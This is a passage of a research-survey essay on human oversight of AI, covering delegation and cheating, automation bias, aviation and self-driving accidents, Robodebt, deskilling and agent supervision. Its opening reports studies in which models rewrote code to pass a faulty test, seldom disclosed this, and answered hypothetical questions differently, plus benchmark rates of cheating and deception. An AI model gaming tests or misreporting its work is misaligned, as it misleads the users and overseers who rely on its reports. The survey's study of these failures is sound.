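Some current models also cheat when nobody has asked them to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that included a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those. When the researchers instead described similar dilemmas and asked GPT-5.6 Sol what it would do, it chose the shortcut in none of 200 cases. A company that vets a model by asking what it would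 do could easily be misled.

Simple warnings now work much better on some models. In *CheatBench* (2026), adding "Don't cheat!" to the end of the instructions reduced GPT-6 Astra's cheating from 47% of tasks to 3%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 46% to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) reports that active deception in software work fell from 63% to 18% when models were told to be honest and allowed to refuse.

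Refusing more often isn't always better. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75% of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. People who hid Jews during the Second World War were breaking rules of this kind, and a helper who refused to break any rule would have been useless to them.

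Even appropriate refusals by a model protect other people only if the user can't easily switch to a model that complies. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### Small stakes and short sessions

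Participants in the main die-roll experiments could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. They were Americans recruited online for a single session, with no colleagues or reputation to consider. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers defended the game by pointing out that behaviour in it predicts real dishonesty such as fare-dodging. That is a good reason to think the game measures something real, but it doesn't show that 85% of managers would cheat if given a similar dial.

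The small sums may matter less than they seem to, since larger payments hardly changed honesty in die-roll experiments without AI. The single session is a more serious limitation. People who delegate every day might become careless about what they ask for, or they might learn what vague instructions lead to and write better ones. After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such a task themselves than delegate it, but an office worker with hundreds of reports to file may not have that option.

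### When delegation helps people cooperate

Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played a game in which each player starts with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

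When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players set a program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, a gap at least this large in favour of delegation would appear about one time in six even if delegation made no difference.

The proposed explanation is that a program commits its owner to a plan. A person playing round by round may be tempted to let others pay, or may stop paying after feeling betrayed, but the program keeps following the plan. Self-interest also favours cooperation in this game. Someone who pays a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20, while someone who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps only 4 on average.

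The die-roll and fund experiments are compatible, since in both, delegation replaces a series of decisions with one made in advance. In the fund game, this protects a sensible plan from temptation and anger. In the die-roll task, it means a person never has to look at a one and report a six. Whether delegation preserves people's values may therefore depend on whether those values influence them more when they plan or when they act.

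Cooperation did not clearly improve in groups of three people and three programs. Of these 16 groups, 11 succeeded. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

### How people treat artificial partners

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people treat artificial and human partners of equal ability. People were clearly less generous and helpful towards artificial partners, for example sharing less money with them. They also felt less guilt and held the machines less responsible for results. They trusted both kinds of partner about equally and performed tasks about equally well with each.

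This is a moral failing if the program represents a person who has a use for money, but not necessarily otherwise, since the program itself has none. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han et al., 2026) warns that people may routinely exploit AI if rules require every AI to be cooperative. Knowing that a partner is a machine seems to be enough to change people's behaviour. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, until the other players learned they were playing with bots.

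### Could moral AI make people less moral?

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use a mathematical model to study how such exploitation might affect a population over time. Pairs of strangers play a prisoner's dilemma through AIs. In their example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Some people are selfish. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who want to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is. Each person can use an ordinary AI, which does whatever its user wants, or a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate. Both players can see which kind of AI the other has chosen.

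Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are too rare to risk cooperating, so everyone defects and earns 1. When moral AI is available, the model predicts that 60% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The other conditional cooperators see that these users are certain to cooperate, so they cooperate with them. Selfish people see this too, but defect. The users of moral AI then earn 1 on average, conditional cooperators with ordinary AI earn 1.4, and selfish people earn 1.8.

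Ao and Wu assume that the types who earn more become more common. Conditional cooperators earn less, so they become rarer until they make up only a sixth of the population, at which point nobody wants moral AI any more. This happens without any individual's values changing, as in the example of the uploads who agreed to copying.

The model contains no data, and its main assumption is debatable. Parents, schools and laws also shape people's values, and people may refuse to deal with a known cheat. Ao and Wu do consider what happens if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an ordinary AI. In one stable outcome, everybody adopts moral AI, both types earn 3, and conditional cooperators stop declining. But in other stable outcomes selfish people still do better, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee that cooperative people will survive.

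## Experiments on how well people catch an AI's errors

Many people who supervise an AI want to use it honestly and get the right result, but they may not notice its errors. Engineers met this problem in chemical plants and cockpits long before chatbots existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating most of a job can leave a person less able to do the rest.

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who once adjusted a process smoothly may now overshoot and make it oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. When plants ran by hand, some operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what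 the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Yet she takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can't redo the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An automatic system can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until the problem is too big to control.

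Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research and industrial experience, and it fits some AI systems better than others. A programmer can read an agent's code at her own pace, while a reactor operator may have only seconds to act. But Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automation rely on skills they learned by doing the job by hand, and that worry applies to programmers too. Grigorev had such skills when his agent deleted the database, but people who start their careers supervising agents may never acquire them.

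### Vigilance, automation bias and anchoring

*Vigilance decline* is the drop in performance over time when people watch for something rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and slightly under 75% after that. Bainbridge cites this research to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. That seems too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the double steps. The rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands fell much further over a session, though some testers may have concluded that the requests were harmless.

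Even a fresh observer misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target object in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the same rates, someone checking 1,000 pieces of an AI's work would miss 35 errors if 500 pieces were wrong, and three if ten were wrong. A more reliable AI is still safer overall, but each error it makes is more likely to go unnoticed, which matters if the rare errors are the disastrous ones.

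*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to point out, even though the gauges showed them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find the same tendency in real accidents involving cars, airliners and air-defence systems.

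*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or answer one sees. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Nobody thought the wheel's number was evidence about Africa, so an AI's suggestion could influence people who don't trust it. When people follow a machine's wrong answer, it is often impossible to tell whether they trusted the machine or were only anchored by its answer.

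### Doctors who received wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

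| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and the study counted wrong grades, not missed cancers.

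Doctors seem vulnerable to written advice as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to receive either only sound suggestions or some with serious, deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of each group consulted the model. The doctors who received flawed suggestions scored about 14 percentage points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

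Both studies compared against people who had good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below the unaided level. The review adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

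A more specific warning did help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. ChatGPT-5.1's advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Doctors in the treatment group received a general reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice based on the average judgement of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

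That is a useful gain, but it partly moves the job of noticing errors from the doctor to other machines. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light stays green. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself. The trial tested the doctors only once, so we don't know whether they would still pay attention to the light after a year of seeing mostly green.

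Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to do this, such as making people commit to an answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they liked these designs least, which gives a company a reason not to offer them.

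### Combinations compared with people or AI alone

A person can also fail to benefit from an AI that is usually right. In the trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked on written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some later results are better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI.

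In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare such different tasks, they used *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how much individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If a test's standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

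| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something, such as a text | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |

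AI helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This standard is slightly unfair, because a manager has to choose between a person and an AI before seeing the results. The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the combination did clearly better on these tasks than on choices between set options. Results varied greatly, and nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between experiments.

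One set of experiments in the sample shows why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. In recognizing birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and people with the AI were 90% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI reached only 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

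If the person's and the AI's errors in the hotel task were independent, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69% of those disagreements. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people would need to choose correctly in about 60% of the disagreements, which is better than chance but worse than always accepting the AI's answer.

More than 95% of the systems in the sample left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output, as human oversight usually does. The person lowered accuracy on tasks where the AI alone beat a person alone. Models have improved greatly since June 2023, so there are probably many more such tasks now.

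Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing human-AI systems with people alone is useful where the law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI's behaviour doesn't match human values. An overseer who makes routine decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if she stops a rare catastrophe. The meta-analysis did not test this, and Wolfe's results suggest that she is most likely to miss rare events.

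### Whether people can learn when to trust an AI

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

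When people received feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* of 0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The pattern was stronger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse (−0.31). With both, it tended to do better (0.30), though that figure comes from only 24 results. An explanation may make any answer sound convincing until people find out how often the answers are wrong.

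None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on each trial. People gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals.

Outside experiments, people who oversee an AI often get few such signals. A clerk who approves an AI's decision to refuse a loan will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A programmer finds out quickly if an agent's code crashes, but may not find out for years if it contains a security hole. People could therefore become good at catching an AI's common, visible errors while learning nothing about the hidden ones, and they might trust it more as a result.

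### Identifying aircraft

General knowledge of AI might substitute for experience with a particular system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or change it.

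Participants changed their answers 23% of the time overall. They did so more often when the aircraft were harder to identify and when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained. With advisers described that way, they followed the human more readily than the AI, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They take this to mean that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while real expertise makes people more careful.

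That is plausible, but a change of answer may not be a mistake. The main analysis counted every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the people at the top may have been more careful or only more stubborn. Participants also averaged just 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. The curve is least certain at the top, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. A trained air-defence crew would know the aircraft far better, and might rely on the machine less or have had longer to get used to it.

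### Pilots in emergencies they had not rehearsed

The participants in most of these experiments were new to the task or the AI, whereas airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well this preparation works in unfamiliar circumstances. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies presented just as in their regular training. All 18 responded correctly every time, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met before, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

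The obedience and honesty experiments could not separate novelty from pressure. In this study, the pilots and the emergencies stayed the same and mainly the presentation changed, so it is unusually direct evidence that people who perform perfectly in familiar conditions may not do so in unfamiliar ones. However, surprise is also stressful, so pressure may still have played a part. The study also tested skill rather than values, since the pilots wanted to land safely throughout. Geven attributes the result to standard drills, which let pilots practise the response but not the earlier step of recognizing what is wrong. An overseer who has learned to reject an obviously dangerous command may similarly fail to recognize the danger in a script that looks routine.

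Less predictable training can help people handle unfamiliar failures. Dutch researchers had 20 airline pilots practise handling engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small propeller plane that most of them didn't know. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated the same runs. For the other ten, the type of failure was often a surprise, and its timing and the wind varied. Each group practised for about 30 minutes. Then every pilot flew a new scenario in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four of the pilots who didn't land on the runway lost control in the air.

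The groups were small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The assignment wasn't fully random. To even out the groups, the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with extra experience of such planes into the group with predictable training, which probably made the gap smaller. The test came soon after the practice, and nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until a real emergency.

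In a separate test, the pilots with varied training were not clearly better at spotting a false airspeed reading, a problem neither group had practised. Their practice had apparently taught them how engines, rudder and speed interact, rather than how to cope with surprises in general. More general techniques may still help. A study for the European aviation regulator EASA found that pilots who had learned a method for managing their startled reaction gathered information better after an unexpected event.

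Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research for the US aviation regulator in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*. They judged a formal meta-analysis impossible and concluded that training can't cover every unexpected event. They also expect such events to become rarer and more unusual as automation improves. Forty years earlier, Bainbridge had pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators to solve problems using what they know. She also expected the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, to require the greatest investment in operator training.

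## Evidence from human-AI systems in use

Pilots have also failed to recognize an emergency they had practised when it took a different form on a real flight. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident agency BEA recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later, so its final report describes the crew's actions almost second by second.

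### Air France 447

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were at the controls. They had to keep the plane steady, realize that the speed readings were unreliable, and follow a procedure that specifies a nose angle and an engine setting. According to BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds, if the pilot flying the plane had done nothing, it would have rolled gradually to one side but hardly changed altitude. Instead he pulled the nose up sharply. The plane climbed, lost speed and within a minute was stalling, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

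The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The screen listed other faults and a maximum speed, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning came back, so the alarm would have made the right action look like a mistake.

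Both co-pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier. But the exercise took place at low altitude and didn't include the stream of fault messages they faced that night. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

BEA also examined thirteen earlier cases in which similar planes lost their speed readings. Those crews mostly held the plane steady or descended, and none crashed. But apparently none used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. The safety rules therefore relied on a response that crews didn't give, and the crews' general flying skill had hidden the problem.

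A Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in May 2026. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Airbus said it would appeal.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in charge of the car wasn't watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

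Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Still looking down, though the pedestrian is now in plain view |
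| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The system delayed braking partly to give the operator time to take over, but it gave no signal that it was doing so, and its alert came too late for anyone to act on.

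Her phone was streaming a television show. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. This was plain neglect, but the NTSB also calls it a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months before.

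Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that this braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a simple automatic brake might well have been a better safeguard than the operator.

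### What accident records leave out

Flights on which the crew deals with a fault and lands on time don't lead to inquiries. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) estimated that pilots handle about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident that investigators blame on human error. This suggests that accidents are a small and unusual sample of pilots' work. The figure doesn't show how many crashes pilots prevent, because most of the malfunctions were presumably minor.

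Accident reports also rarely show what would have happened without the person. For flight 447, the simulation suggests that the pilot's actions were worse than doing nothing. In Tempe the operator made little difference, since the car would have hit the pedestrian without her too. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The list omits crashes that operators prevented, so it can't show whether having operators was worthwhile.

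Weather forecasting does allow this comparison. Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center can change computer models' forecasts before publishing them. The original forecast remains on file, so both versions can soon be checked against the actual weather. David Novak and colleagues (2014) compared two decades of next-day forecasts of heavy rain. The forecasters improved on the two main American models by 20% to 40%, and on the leading European model by 5% to 15%. Their large changes to temperature forecasts usually helped a lot.

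Human supervision clearly worked here. But the forecasters didn't beat the best statistically corrected combination of models, and models have improved since then, so the forecasters' advantage has probably shrunk. Their conditions were also unusually good: they had hours to decide, could check a model against radar and other models, and learned every day whether they had been right. An operator watching a car that almost never makes a mistake has little chance to learn from such feedback.

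### Robodebt

Giving people time to think isn't enough if their organization doesn't want to hear that its system is wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic and data matching, not AI in the modern sense, but officials had the authority to stop it, and many plans for AI rely on people with that authority.

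A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight. The tax office had only her income for longer periods, so Robodebt spread it evenly across them. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year would be $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, and would tell her she owed money. She then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, whereas Robodebt at its height sent out about that many letters a week.

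Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In early 2015 the Department of Social Services repeatedly warned the Department of Human Services, which had designed Robodebt, that the law might have to change, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The minister signed a document that mentioned this. But the proposal to Cabinet didn't disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and a royal commission later found the proposal misleading.

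Later objections didn't stop the scheme either. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the public was criticizing it heavily by the end of 2016. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on the cases, wrote to the head of her department that it was taking money people didn't owe. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, and that several oversight agencies held inquiries. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt. An appeal might have led to a public ruling against the whole scheme, but the department didn't appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else.

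The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*.

Of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues list, senior officials had the power to intervene and enough information to see the problem, but they seem to have lacked the right intentions. The scheme was expected to save billions of dollars, and an official who stopped it would have had to explain where else the money would come from. Junior staff like Taylor had the right intentions but lacked the power to intervene. People also designed the faulty calculation, so the original error was human rather than a machine fault that went unnoticed. Automation let them repeat it hundreds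 of thousands of times with hardly anyone looking at the individual cases.

### Doctors working without their AI

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. If it happens quickly, even a conscientious overseer may become less able to catch the machine's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

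Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the clinics had the AI, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it, so they still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The true drop is plausibly between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

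The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in medical AI, suggested that the extra workload might have made the doctors less thorough. The results with AI support this explanation. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although randomized trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Either something besides the AI had changed, or the doctors had become so much less careful that the AI couldn't make up for it.

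Three months also seems too short for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like, but it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the AI to draw a box on the screen. If so, the doctors lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and might recover it fairly easily. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling, but it doesn't prove that AI caused it. A trial that introduced the AI at randomly chosen clinics and tested the doctors without it would give much better evidence.

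### Supervising AI agents

Within months, people who use AI agents seem to change how they supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users asked to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Neither Claude Code's 97% approval rate nor the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March 2026 can show by itself how common this is. Changes in users' behavior as they gain experience are more informative.

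In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from checking every step to stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting.

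The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as the user interrupted it. About a third of its pauses offered the user a choice between approaches, and only about a tenth asked for approval or confirmation before an action. A person's involvement therefore depends partly on the agent's judgement of when to ask, and that judgement helps little when the agent is confident but wrong.

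Outside programming, many companies have limited how much agents do without human intervention. Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or work with agents and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Anthropic estimated that, for agents built on its models, a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, and 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Claude made these estimates itself from limited information, and a person who is involved may still not be paying attention.

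Experienced developers can review AI's work carefully. In a 2025 experiment by the research organization METR, 16 developers worked on large software projects they knew well. Three-quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed it had made them faster. The tools are now far better, and developers who run many agents at once can't read everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

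Those shortcuts save time but skip the middle of the work, where the best clues may be. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. A person reading the full record might have noticed that evidence. However, all these runs failed, and contradictory evidence may be just as common in runs that succeed.

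### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

An AI agent can make a mistake without changing its user's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with an AI distort how people see the world, what they value or what they do. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings on a smaller set.

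The models rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment from none to severe. They rated potential rather than actual disempowerment because a conversation seldom shows what the user did next.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's far-fetched theory of persecution | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" instead of helping her decide what matters to her | About 1 in 2,100 |
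| Actions | Claude writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it word for word | About 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, with roughly 700 in the sample that could distort users' value judgements. Mild cases were much more common, at around 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Users typically asked for a verdict or a script, often repeatedly, and Claude supplied it. Claude rarely pushed them into these exchanges.

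Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. But ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it wrote and then expressed regret, saying that the words hadn't sounded like them. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. Someone who still holds a false belief doesn't feel the regret that can warn people they have acted against their values.

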